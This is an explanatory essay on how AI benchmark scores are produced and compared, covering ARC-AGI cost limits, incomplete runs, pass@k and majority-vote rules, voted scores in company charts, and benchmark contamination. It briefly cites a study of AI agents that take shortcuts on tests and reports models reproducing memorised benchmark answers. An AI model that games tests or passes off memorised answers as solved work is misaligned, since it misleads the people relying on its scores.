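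In 2025 a Kaggle entry had four L4 graphics chips for 12 hours, which Chollet and colleagues valued at about $50. Each run had to answer 240 tasks, 120 semi-private and 120 private, so this comes to about 21 cents per task. That agrees with the 20 cents per task that Chollet and colleagues report for the winning entry, which scored 24%. ARC Prize's description of the competition implies 42 cents per task, but that figure counts only the 120 tasks in one test set. The leaderboard's $10,000 cap therefore allows about 400 times as much spending per task as the Kaggle limit, rather than the 200 times implied by the 42-cent figure.

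A dollar cap also differs from a hardware cap because the amount of computing it allows changes with prices. Four L4 chips can do the same amount of arithmetic in 12 hours in any year. For $10,000, a tester gets 17 million tokens at $600 per million and 167 million at $60, so two API models tested a year apart may both have met the cap with very different amounts of computing. Converting the hardware cap into dollars creates the same problem. ARC Prize said the 2025 machines provided twice as much computing as the 2024 machines, but the dollar value it gave them was five times as high.

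The dollar cap also affects which scores readers see. ARC Prize leaves systems that cost $10,000 or more off its leaderboard chart. After the March 2025 repricing, Sherwood News noticed that o3's highest score, 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, was no longer on the chart. Someone who saw only the chart could have thought that no system had scored that high.

Systems with small computing budgets can now score well on ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 competition winner, which Faisal reports scored 91.25% on the private tasks, ran offline, as did the 2025 winner, which scored 24%. A budget is therefore a poor guide to a score unless the reader also knows when the test took place.

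### Runs that did not finish

More computing also means more chances for a run to fail. In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the released o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini at every effort setting. At high effort, most requests failed or timed out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the results that did come back:

| Model at high effort | ARC-AGI-1 tasks answered | Accuracy on those | ARC-AGI-2 tasks answered | Accuracy on those |
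|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37 of 100 | 82% | 15 of 120 | 6% |
| o4-mini | 29 of 100 | 89% | 11 of 120 | 18% |

The answered tasks were not a random selection, so o4-mini's lead over o3 on both benchmarks and o3's rise from 53% at medium effort to 82% can't be taken at face value. Answers that came back early were more often right, and wrong answers tended to use more tokens. The tasks with no answer were also ones that models with less computing power tended to miss. The 37 answered tasks were therefore mostly easy ones.

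o3's accuracy of 82% on 37 tasks means about 30 correct answers, so its score on all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 30%, if it missed the other 63, to 93%, if it solved them all. For o4-mini, the range is 26% to 97%. Because the missing tasks were harder, ARC Prize treats 82% for o3 and 89% for o4-mini as upper bounds. This narrows the ranges, but they still overlap, so they don't show which model would score higher.

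ARC Prize usually counts unanswered tasks as wrong. That is fair when seven of 100 are missing, as in o3's medium-effort run. At high effort, it would have given o3 30%, less than the 41% it scored at low effort, and the result would have measured how reliably OpenAI's servers responded. ARC Prize left the high-effort runs off the leaderboard. Its current policy is to omit any effort level it can't complete reliably and to say so.

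The partial data is more useful for comparing effort levels on the same tasks. ARC Prize found that on tasks o3 had answered at both medium and high effort, high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answers, so the extra computing often did not improve the answers on easy tasks. The missing results would have shown whether it helped on hard ones.

### Curves that cross and prices that fall

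The completed runs from the same test show that a ranking can depend on the effort setting. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, while o4-mini scored 21% and 42%. o3 was well ahead at equal settings, but o4-mini at medium matched o3 at low. ARC Prize published the costs of these two settings on ARC-AGI-2, which were $0.23 per task for o4-mini at medium and $1.22 for o3 at low. o4-mini was therefore the better choice for a buyer who needed about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, though only o3 reached 50%.

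Scores that rise with cost don't always come from a single system. At the end of 2025, the winning competition entry, a fine-tuned open model, had 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task. ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an API model used on its own, at 37.6% on the semi-private tasks for $2.20 per task. It also listed a program by Poetiq, which makes many calls to Gemini 3 Pro, at 54% for $30 per task. Each step costs 11 to 14 times as much as the last and adds 14 to 16 points, but the results don't show that spending 11 times as much on the competition entry would have raised its score to 37.6%.

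The cost of reaching a given score has fallen quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $0.05 per task, while the older o1-pro cost about $11 per task for a similar result, according to The Decoder. In December 2025, in a post that Willison quotes, ARC Prize announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize compared this with the o3 preview's 88% at about $4,500 per task and called the change a 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year.

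That factor depends on the latest repricing of o3. It would be about 290 with the December 2024 price and about 2,900 with the o1-pro price. Cheaper tokens didn't cause the fall either. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $168 per million output tokens, about twice the $80 that ARC Prize assumed for o3. At that price, the $11.64 spent per task buys at most 69,000 tokens, while the o3 preview used about 57 million per task. So the later model used at least 800 times fewer billed tokens, not many more than o3 used for one of its 1,024 samples. The difference in computing may be smaller, since GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much per token as the ordinary GPT-5.2 and probably uses more computing for each token.

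By July 2026 the price had dropped much further. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 89.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at two cents per task, slightly above the o3 preview's best score and at roughly 1/200,000 of the cost. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 61.4% at four cents, well above the score of the Poetiq program that had cost $30 seven months earlier. These comparisons are good evidence of what a buyer can now get for the money, but they don't show how much of the saving came from better reasoning and how much from training on ARC-like puzzles.

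DeepSeek's model also gained more from extra effort on the harder test. Going from low to maximum effort raised its score by 5 points on ARC-AGI-1, from 84.0%, and by about 15 points on ARC-AGI-2, from 46.0%. The gain was uneven across tasks. The model solved the public ARC-AGI-2 task 0934a4d8 at high effort but failed it at both low and maximum effort.

Near the top of a benchmark, extra computing power raises the score less because few unsolved tasks remain. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum effort, and on ARC-AGI-2 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists five models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in October and November 2026 that all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The score can no longer distinguish those models, although their costs still might.

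## One answer, majority voting and picking the best of many answers

Many systems use extra computing power to sample more answers to each question. The rule for turning those answers into a score can matter as much as the model. In the worked example below, the same model on the same questions scores 35%, 52% or nearly 100%, depending on the rule.

### Four ways to score a model's samples

The simplest scoring rule is to grade one answer per question. The score, pass@1, measures the chance that a single answer to a randomly chosen question is right. Testers often average many samples per question to get a steadier estimate, so a pass@1 score based on 64 samples does not mean the model had 64 chances to get each question right.

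Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. It measures coverage, meaning how many questions the model can solve at all within k tries. A tester could draw exactly k samples and count the questions with at least one right answer, but that estimate is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number of samples n, count the correct ones c, and calculate

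pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

for each question, then average over the questions. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include no right answer. If two of ten samples are right, there are 252 ways to pick five, and 56 of them miss both right answers. Pass@5 is then 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

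Estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed success rate, gives results that are too low on average. Suppose a model is right half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and the tester draws two samples. Both are wrong a quarter of the time, exactly one is right half the time, and both are right a quarter of the time. The estimates in these cases are 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5%. The proper formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%.

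The number of samples used to estimate pass@k varies. *PythonSaga* (2024) mentions that StarCoder's developers drew 200 samples per problem for open models, including StarCoder itself, and 20 for API models. Both sample sizes give the right pass@1 on average, but the API scores are noisier, and 20 samples are too few to calculate pass@100.

Majority voting has a model answer the same question several times and submits the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method for models that reason step by step, and reported large gains on all four models it tested. Voting needs no answer key, so anyone can use it. Companies often use cons@64, short for "consensus", for how often the most common of 64 answers is right.

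The fourth rule uses a checker, which may be a program or another model, to pick the best sample. The score then depends on the model's coverage and on how good the checker is. With a perfect checker, the score would equal pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested two ways of selecting a sample on HumanEval with a coding model called Codex-S. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 44.5% when they picked the program to which the model itself gave the highest average probability per token, and 77.5% when they used the benchmark's own tests to pick. Those tests also decide what counts as correct, so 77.5% measures coverage, and users could not obtain that score without the tests.

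Comparing scores produced under different rules can make a weak model look as good as a strong one. In the same paper, an older model called GPT-J solved 27.7% of the problems when given 100 tries at each, about the same as the 28.8% that the largest Codex model solved with one try. With one try, GPT-J solved 11.6%.

A checker can also reject a right answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts "rescues", where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, separately from "regressions", where it does the opposite. On 100 questions, a checker with ten rescues and eight regressions raises the score by two points, and so does a checker with two rescues and no regressions, although the second is much safer to rely on.

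### A worked example

Suppose that on each question in the first half of a test, a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. On each question in the second half, it gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 20%.

| Rule | What it measures | First half | Second half | Whole test |
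|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer (pass@1) | Average reliability | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Vote of 64 | Whether the most common answer is right | Nearly 100% | About 3.5% | About 52% |
| Two independent tries (pass@2) | Coverage in two tries | 64% | 51% | 57.5% |
| 64 independent tries (pass@64) | Coverage in 64 tries | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

In a vote of 64 on the first half, the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer about three, so the right answer almost always wins. On the second half, the common mistake gets about 32 votes and the right answer about 19. The right answer still wins occasionally by luck, but far less often than the 30% of the time that a single answer would be right. If those 32 votes had been split evenly among ten different mistakes, the right answer would have won on the second half too. The right answer only needs more votes than any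 single wrong answer, so it can win with much less than half the votes.

The chance of missing twice is 0.6² on the first half and 0.7² on the second, and pass@2 is one minus that chance. The chance of missing all 64 times is negligible on both halves.

The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. A second model that always gives the same answer to the same question and is right on 45% of the questions would score 45% under every rule in the table. It would beat the first model by ten points when each gives one answer, but lose to it under the other three rules.

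More votes can lower a score. Suppose every question on a test has two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. It scores 65.0% with one sample, 66.2% with a vote of three and 65.4% with a vote of five. As the number of votes grows, the score falls towards 50%, because the model ends up getting every easy question right and every hard one wrong. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived this pattern mathematically and found it in practice. For example, GPT-3.5's score on high-school physics questions rose at first and then fell as they added votes.

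Majority voting can raise a model's average score even when it makes a right answer less likely on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small open-weight models for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Voting raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. These counts include every decrease, however small, so they overstate the harm. The averages still rose because the gains were larger than the losses. Agreement among the samples was a poor guide to when voting was safe. Even where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

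Models that reason at length tend to repeat their mistakes more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that on questions with open-ended answers, turning reasoning on cut the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. Agreement among such a model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that the shared answer is right. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, no scheme that gave more weight to confident samples reliably beat a plain majority vote.

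### ARC's two attempts and its free checker

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 accept two answers for each test input, which makes voting more useful than on a test that accepts one. In the worked example, the right answer on the second half is nearly always the second most common one. A system that submitted the two most common answers from 64 samples would score nearly 100%, compared with 52% if it submitted one. Two independent tries would score only 57.5%, partly because the model may give the same wrong answer twice. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman avoids this repetition by submitting only functions that produce different grids.

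A system can also test candidate programs on the worked examples in each task. Ryan Greenblatt's system, described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), relied on this. In its fullest version, GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each task. The system picked the 12 most promising failures and showed GPT-4o what each had produced on the examples, and GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 revised programs. The system kept the programs that got every example right, ran them on the test input, and took a majority vote among their outputs.

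The vote was necessary because a program can fit all the examples and still get the test wrong, as the left-hand-colour rule does in the four-cell puzzle. A third submission per test input made little difference. Greenblatt's score on 100 public tasks was 50% with three submissions, the number the original ARC rules allowed, and 48% with two.

His breakdown of the 50% shows how much depended on things other than the number of samples:

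| Programs per task | Score on 100 public tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,024 with the best prompt | 30% |
| 2,048 with the best prompt | 34% |
| 5,120 with several prompts | 37% |
| 5,120 with several prompts, plus about 3,000 revisions | 50% |

Each doubling of the number of programs from the best prompt added about three points. Greenblatt estimated that the system would have needed 100,000 programs to reach 50% with that prompt and no revisions. "Thousands of samples from GPT-4o" is therefore an incomplete description of the test conditions, because two systems that fit it could score 37% and 50%.

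Berman's program used the examples throughout the search, as Claude revised the best functions over up to four generations. It scored each function by how many example grids it got completely right and how many cells it got right in the remaining grids. Some prompts combined several functions, with at least one that solved each example, so that the search did not lose a function that had solved only the hardest example.

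Berman tested whether the generations helped by running two versions of the program on 60 training tasks, each with 200 calls per task. The version with four generations of 50 calls solved 45 tasks, and the version with a single generation of 200 solved 42. This difference is weak evidence. Even if the first version had solved the same 42 tasks and three more, a three-to-none split in either direction would occur by chance one time in four. The stronger evidence is that 19 of the 45 solutions came from later generations.

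Many ARC-AGI-2 rules were too complicated to write neatly in Python, so in 2025 Berman switched to plain English. According to *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, xAI's Grok 4 wrote up to 40 sets of instructions per task, and other copies of Grok 4 tested them by trying to follow them on the examples. This check is less reliable than running Python, because a copy can misapply correct instructions. The system still scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task.

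Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that a similar method raised the scores of cheap models two- to threefold. The method reached 34% on ARC-AGI-2 with open-weight models and 95% with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the choice of model still matters even with search and selection.

Many benchmarks have no built-in way for a system to check its answers. Unlike an ARC task, a mathematics exam question doesn't come with solved examples of the same hidden rule, so the system has to vote or use a model to judge its answers. Berman makes the same point about open-ended tasks, where the judge may be no better at reasoning than the model it is judging. A large gain from selection on ARC is therefore weak evidence that the same method would help on other benchmarks.

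ARC Prize's report on the o3 preview doesn't explain how the 6 or 1,024 samples per task became an answer. Chollet wrote in the report that outsiders could "only speculate" about how o3 worked, and presumed that some kind of evaluator model guided its search. ARC accepts only two answers, so something must have chosen among the samples without seeing the answer key, perhaps a vote or a trained scorer. The score of 87.5% therefore should not be read as pass@1,024.

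If o3's answers were chosen by a vote, its score of 87.5% is roughly the share of tasks on which the right grid was among its most common answers, and other testers could apply the same rule to any model. If they were chosen by a scorer that OpenAI kept private, a second model contributed to the score, and nobody else could have repeated the procedure.

### Voted scores in company announcements

OpenAI had used both methods when it announced o1 three months before the o3 test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students:

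| Rule | Average correct out of 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.1 | 74% |
| Vote of 64 | 12.5 | 83% |
| Best of 1,000, chosen by a trained scorer | 13.9 | 93% |

The post states how each score was obtained, but its opening sentence says only that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US". That ranking is based on the score of 13.9, for which o1 answered each question 1,000 times. OpenAI gives no ranking for the score of 11.1, which is the most comparable to a student sitting the exam once.

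In the same post, majority voting erases a lead. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77.3% with one answer and the earlier o1-preview scored 73.3%. With a majority vote over 64 answers, they scored 78.0% and 78.3%, a difference of less than one question. So o1 was more reliable on a single answer, but the two models' most common answers were about equally good.

OpenAI tested a specially trained version of o1 on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit 50 programs per problem. The model scored 213 points when a selection method chose the 50, and would have averaged 156 with randomly chosen submissions. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection method. The 362 points measure coverage, because the contest's grader picked out the best submissions. The model could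 write programs good enough for a gold medal but could not reliably identify them.

In February 2025, xAI announced Grok 3 with a chart of scores on the new AIME exam. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives 93.3% for the reasoning version, "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". According to Tech Edition, the chart showed two Grok 3 models ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini-high but left out that model's own score from 64 votes. OpenAI employees objected. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores for one answer:

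| Model | AIME 2025, one answer |
|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% |

Voting raised Grok 3's score by 16 points, turning a nine-point deficit into a lead of nearly seven. The OpenAI model's score came from MathArena, an independent testing site, so other conditions may have differed.

xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", as LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reports. This is partly right, since OpenAI had published voted scores for o1. But OpenAI's 2024 chart compared its own models and showed both kinds of score, with a solid bar for one answer and a shaded extension for the vote. xAI also published its scores for one answer, so a careful reader could find the fair comparison. The problem was the chart, which invited readers to compare 64 answers from one company's model with one answer from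 another's.

There is a reasonable case for reporting voted scores. A user can get the same result without the company's help by running a model 64 times and taking the most common answer. Companies also sell products that run several copies of a model on a problem. Scientific American reported that the multi-agent version of Grok 4 cost $300 a month, compared with $30 for the regular one. A score from a single answer would understate how well such a product performs.

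Few users will pay for 64 answers to every question, and those who would could spend the money on a better model instead. Voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as the whole numbers in AIME, because 64 essays or pieces of software will rarely include two that are identical. A voted score is therefore good evidence of what a model can achieve on questions with short answers, but it can't be used to rank that model against one that answered once. The simplest solution is to publish both the single-answer score and the voted score for every model in the chart.

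Footnotes in 2026 still leave room for this kind of mixing. In August, *The table was honest*, a post on the blog Onyx Digital Intelligence, examined xAI's table of results for Grok 4.6. According to a footnote, the other companies' scores are "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". This rule is generous to the competitors, whose models had the best score on seven of the ten benchmarks. But when a company has published both a single-answer score and a voted one, the rule will usually select the voted score. The table could then compare scores obtained under different sampling rules, even though xAI did not intend to favour its own model.

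## Training on a benchmark's own data before the test

A company can also raise a model's score before the test by training it on material related to the benchmark. The phrase "training on the benchmark" is vague because it covers everything from copying the answers to ordinary practice. Such training may break the benchmark's rules, inflate the score above what the system would get on new questions of the same kind, or make comparisons with systems that had no such training unfair. It can have one of these effects without the others.

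| What the model trained on | Does it break the rules? | Does it inflate the score? | Does it spoil a comparison with untrained systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions with their answers | Yes, if deliberate | Yes | Yes |
| Test questions without answers | Yes, if deliberate | Sometimes | Yes, if it helped |
| The official training questions | No | No | Yes |
| Synthetic look-alikes | Usually not | Only if they copy test questions | Yes |
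| General practice at the type of task | No | No | Often |

The first two rows are contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers are in the training data. Questions without answers are more useful for training on some benchmarks than on others. They are very useful for ARC-AGI, because each question includes worked examples that show the rule in use, and a person can usually find the answer within minutes. A company that kept the semi-private tasks sent to its servers could write its own answer key. There is no public evidence that any company did this, but Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that sending the tasks to commercial APIs creates some risk of a leak.

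Training on the official training questions or on similar synthetic ones, by contrast, makes a system better at ARC tasks, including ones it has never seen, so its score accurately measures its skill at ARC. The score is misleading only as a measure of how efficiently the system learns, as with the 47.5% that the MIT and Cornell team reached after training on synthetic tasks.

The boundaries between the rows are not always clear. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, reviews research on how test material gets past the usual filters. Many developers search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but this search misses paraphrased questions and can also miss datasets built from the benchmark. Information can leak without any test material in the training data if developers test many versions of a system on the same withheld questions and keep the version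 that scores best.

A thorough check therefore has to compare meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a check on 1,535 tasks used to train a model to work at a computer's command line. The team compared them with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking first for shared passages of text, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks that ask for the same thing in other words. This requires access to the training data, so outsiders can't do it for most API models.

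### Remembered answers in SWE-bench Verified

A model can learn test answers without anyone cheating. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a larger benchmark. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The programmers' original fixes are public, so a company that trains on public code will probably train on some of the answers.

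In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description didn't include.

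Flawed tests and contaminated training data make each other worse. The tests for one Django problem require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for, so a programmer who had only the description would almost certainly fail. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. This was one of 31 problems GPT-5.2 solved that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a test of 500 problems, 31 are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't claim that memory explains all 31.

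To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 was given the official fix and had up to 15 turns to draw out details. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed those details itself. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to produce the corrected line of code.

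This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. OpenAI published no estimate of what the models would have scored without the exposure. The effect doesn't cancel out just because every model had some exposure, since it can raise one model's score more than another's. For example, one model may have memorized fixes for ten problems it couldn't otherwise solve, while another may have memorized only fixes it could have written anyway.

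OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation because of faulty tasks rather than contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, mostly because the tests and the instructions don't match. By then the best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

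### Practice at the type of task

Even if every test question is removed from the training data, a model can still be trained on the type of task being tested (the last row of the table). In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how far this practice can distort a comparison. They call it training on the test task and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

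They tested 56 open-weight models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights on two benchmarks. MMLU asks multiple-choice questions about many school and university subjects, and GSM8K consists of mathematics word problems. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the model's training compute, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is the gain from further training. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. When a newer and an older model have the same training compute, only the last term differs, so θ is the newer model's average advantage. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

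From late 2023, developers began to describe training methods that prepare a model for benchmarks, such as mixing instructions and answers into the general training data. To test whether the newer models scored higher because of such preparation or because they were better, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained all 56 models further on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

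Models with more training compute still scored higher after the extra training, so it hadn't made them all look alike. Among the older models, differences in compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the extra training and 95% after 64,000 examples. The extra training had removed a source of differences unrelated to the models' size and general training.

The researchers also reproduced the newer models' advantage by giving copies of the older models the extra training. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups then received further training, the gap disappeared.

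The researchers' best evidence that memorised test questions were not the main cause of the newer models' lead comes from changing the format. Testers usually score the ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, by checking which answer text the model rates most likely to follow the question. The newer models had no significant lead in that format, but a large one appeared when the researchers listed the same answers as options and asked the model to choose one. On MMLU they made the opposite change, and the lead vanished. A model that had memorised the facts in the test would have an advantage in either format, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple-choice questions.

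After equal training for each test, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, with one moving 21, and by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking. Before this training, every model in the Pythia family had scored no better than chance on MMLU, while the Qwen 1.5 models did well. Afterwards both families followed nearly the same curve. A very low score can therefore mean that a model has not learned how to take the test.

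The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, none of which reasoned at length like o3. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 chat models and on five more benchmarks, so the effect isn't limited to MMLU and GSM8K. These results don't establish how large the effect is on ARC-AGI, which people began arguing about publicly in December 2024.

### The "tuned" o3 preview

ARC Prize labelled the o3 preview "tuned" in its chart of the model's results. According to a note in ARC Prize's report, OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 tasks. OpenAI gave no further details. ARC Prize later described the figure as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which would be much more serious, because 75% of the full 1,000 tasks is 750, including at least 350 meant for evaluation. The earlier wording is more specific and probably correct.

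OpenAI did not break the benchmark's rules by training on the public training tasks. Those tasks are meant to teach the format and the basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry, needed for the other tasks. Chollet defended the training on these grounds and added that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC tasks. An OpenAI employee said that the ARC tasks were "a tiny fraction" of o3's training data and that the final model was not fine-tuned further for any particular domain.

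The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* disagrees, although its author grants that almost all AI labs do the same. The critics' better argument was about comparison. ARC Prize's chart showed o3 far above earlier OpenAI models without the "tuned" label, so a reader could attribute the whole difference to progress in reasoning. Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, accepted that the test was legitimate under its rules, but complained that viewers of OpenAI's announcement could think o3 had taken it with only a few examples, as a person would. He also objected that the charts left out the MIT team's result, which lay between those of o1 and o3.

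That omission matters because the "tuned" label affects only some comparisons. The MIT team and the leading Kaggle teams had all trained on ARC tasks, and many of them also updated their models' weights during the test. If Chollet was right about the synthetic data, o3 had less ARC practice than they did. So the label is no reason to discount o3's lead over MindsAI, though the difference in computing still is. The label is a reason for caution about o3's lead over GPT-4o, o1 and Claude.

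*Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, an essay written the day after o3 was announced, applies the same standard to o3 and the Kaggle entries. It describes ARC as appealing because a solver was supposed to need little or no training on the puzzles, and expresses disappointment that the best Kaggle entries of 2024 had trained on them heavily. A footnote raises the question of whether o3 would have done as well without the 300 ARC tasks it was trained on.

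OpenAI's phrase "tiny fraction" doesn't settle that question. A small share of the training data can have a large effect if it teaches the model what a test requires, as it did with the Pythia models. But those models were trained on tens of thousands of examples, far more than OpenAI's 300 tasks. OpenAI could have used each task many times, for instance by having the model attempt it repeatedly and rewarding the successful attempts, but it hasn't said whether it did. People also argued about whether "fine-tuning" was the right word. This hardly matters for comparing scores, since the model was trained on the 300 tasks whether they came in a separate stage or in the general mix.

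The critics' premise also has a weakness, because the public ARC tasks had been online since 2019 and some may well have been in earlier models' training data. GPT-4o scored 5% with no known ARC training, but that doesn't rule out ARC puzzles in its training data.

### The missing control

A control model built like the o3 preview, but not trained on the 300 tasks, would have settled most of this if ARC Prize had tested it with six samples on the same semi-private questions. If it had scored 70%, nearly all of o3's lead over o1 would have come from something other than training on ARC tasks. If it had scored 35%, that training would have accounted for about 40 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference would have a standard error of about 4 points, so an effect smaller than about 8 points could go undetected.

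ARC Prize wrote in December 2024 that it had "not yet tested the ARC-untrained model". According to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed that results from such a model would have been the best thing to present. The test would have been affordable, since ARC Prize currently estimates that the six-sample run cost $2,680. But OpenAI may never have built an otherwise identical model without the ARC tasks, since its employee's description suggests that it mixed them into o3's general training.

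OpenAI could have run a cheaper check with the 100 public training tasks it left out. If o3 solved those much less often than the 300 it was trained on, that would mean it had memorised some answers. Equal results would be evidence against memorisation, but they wouldn't show how much training on the 300 tasks had improved o3's performance on ARC puzzles in general.

OpenAI said it had not trained the o3 model released in April 2025 directly on ARC, but comparing that model with the earlier preview cannot isolate the effect of such training. The released o3 scored 53% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at medium effort, nearly 23 points below the preview's lower score. Marcus took this as a failure to replicate the preview's result, which he said "speaks volumes". ARC Prize lists four other differences between the two: the released o3 was a different model, it could also process images,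 it had less computing available at test time, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products. Any of these could have lowered the score, and the reduced computing very likely did.

ARC Prize thinks even the released model probably had some indirect exposure to the public tasks. ARC Prize ran the original test itself, so the 75.7% is a real result. Marcus would have a stronger case if he argued only that nobody else could repeat the test or vary its conditions, because OpenAI never released the preview.

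### Colour codes and "overfitting on knowledge"

A year later ARC Prize found signs of ARC training in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's test prompt presents the grids as lists of integers, and doesn't mention ARC or say that the integers stand for colours. Yet while solving a task, the model wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours ARC uses for 3 and 6.

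Even if the model picked two different colours from ARC's ten, it would match both to the right numbers by chance only once in 90 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. The model can't have used the colour codes of ordinary text terminals either, because there 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. It had evidently learned ARC's colour scheme in training and recognised an ARC puzzle from the layout of the numbers.

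ARC Prize connects this finding with a problem it calls overfitting on knowledge. A withheld test set exposes ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. It gives less protection if its tasks closely resemble the public ones and the model has trained on an enormous number of similar tasks, because the model may then have seen something close to every rule in the test.

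*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could train a model on ARC-like tasks before the test. The company asks a model to invent new tasks and solve them, and a program checks the solutions. The company then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process with the improved model. Because a program does the checking, this loop can produce millions of tasks without human help. A model trained this way would have much less need to work out an unfamiliar rule during the test.

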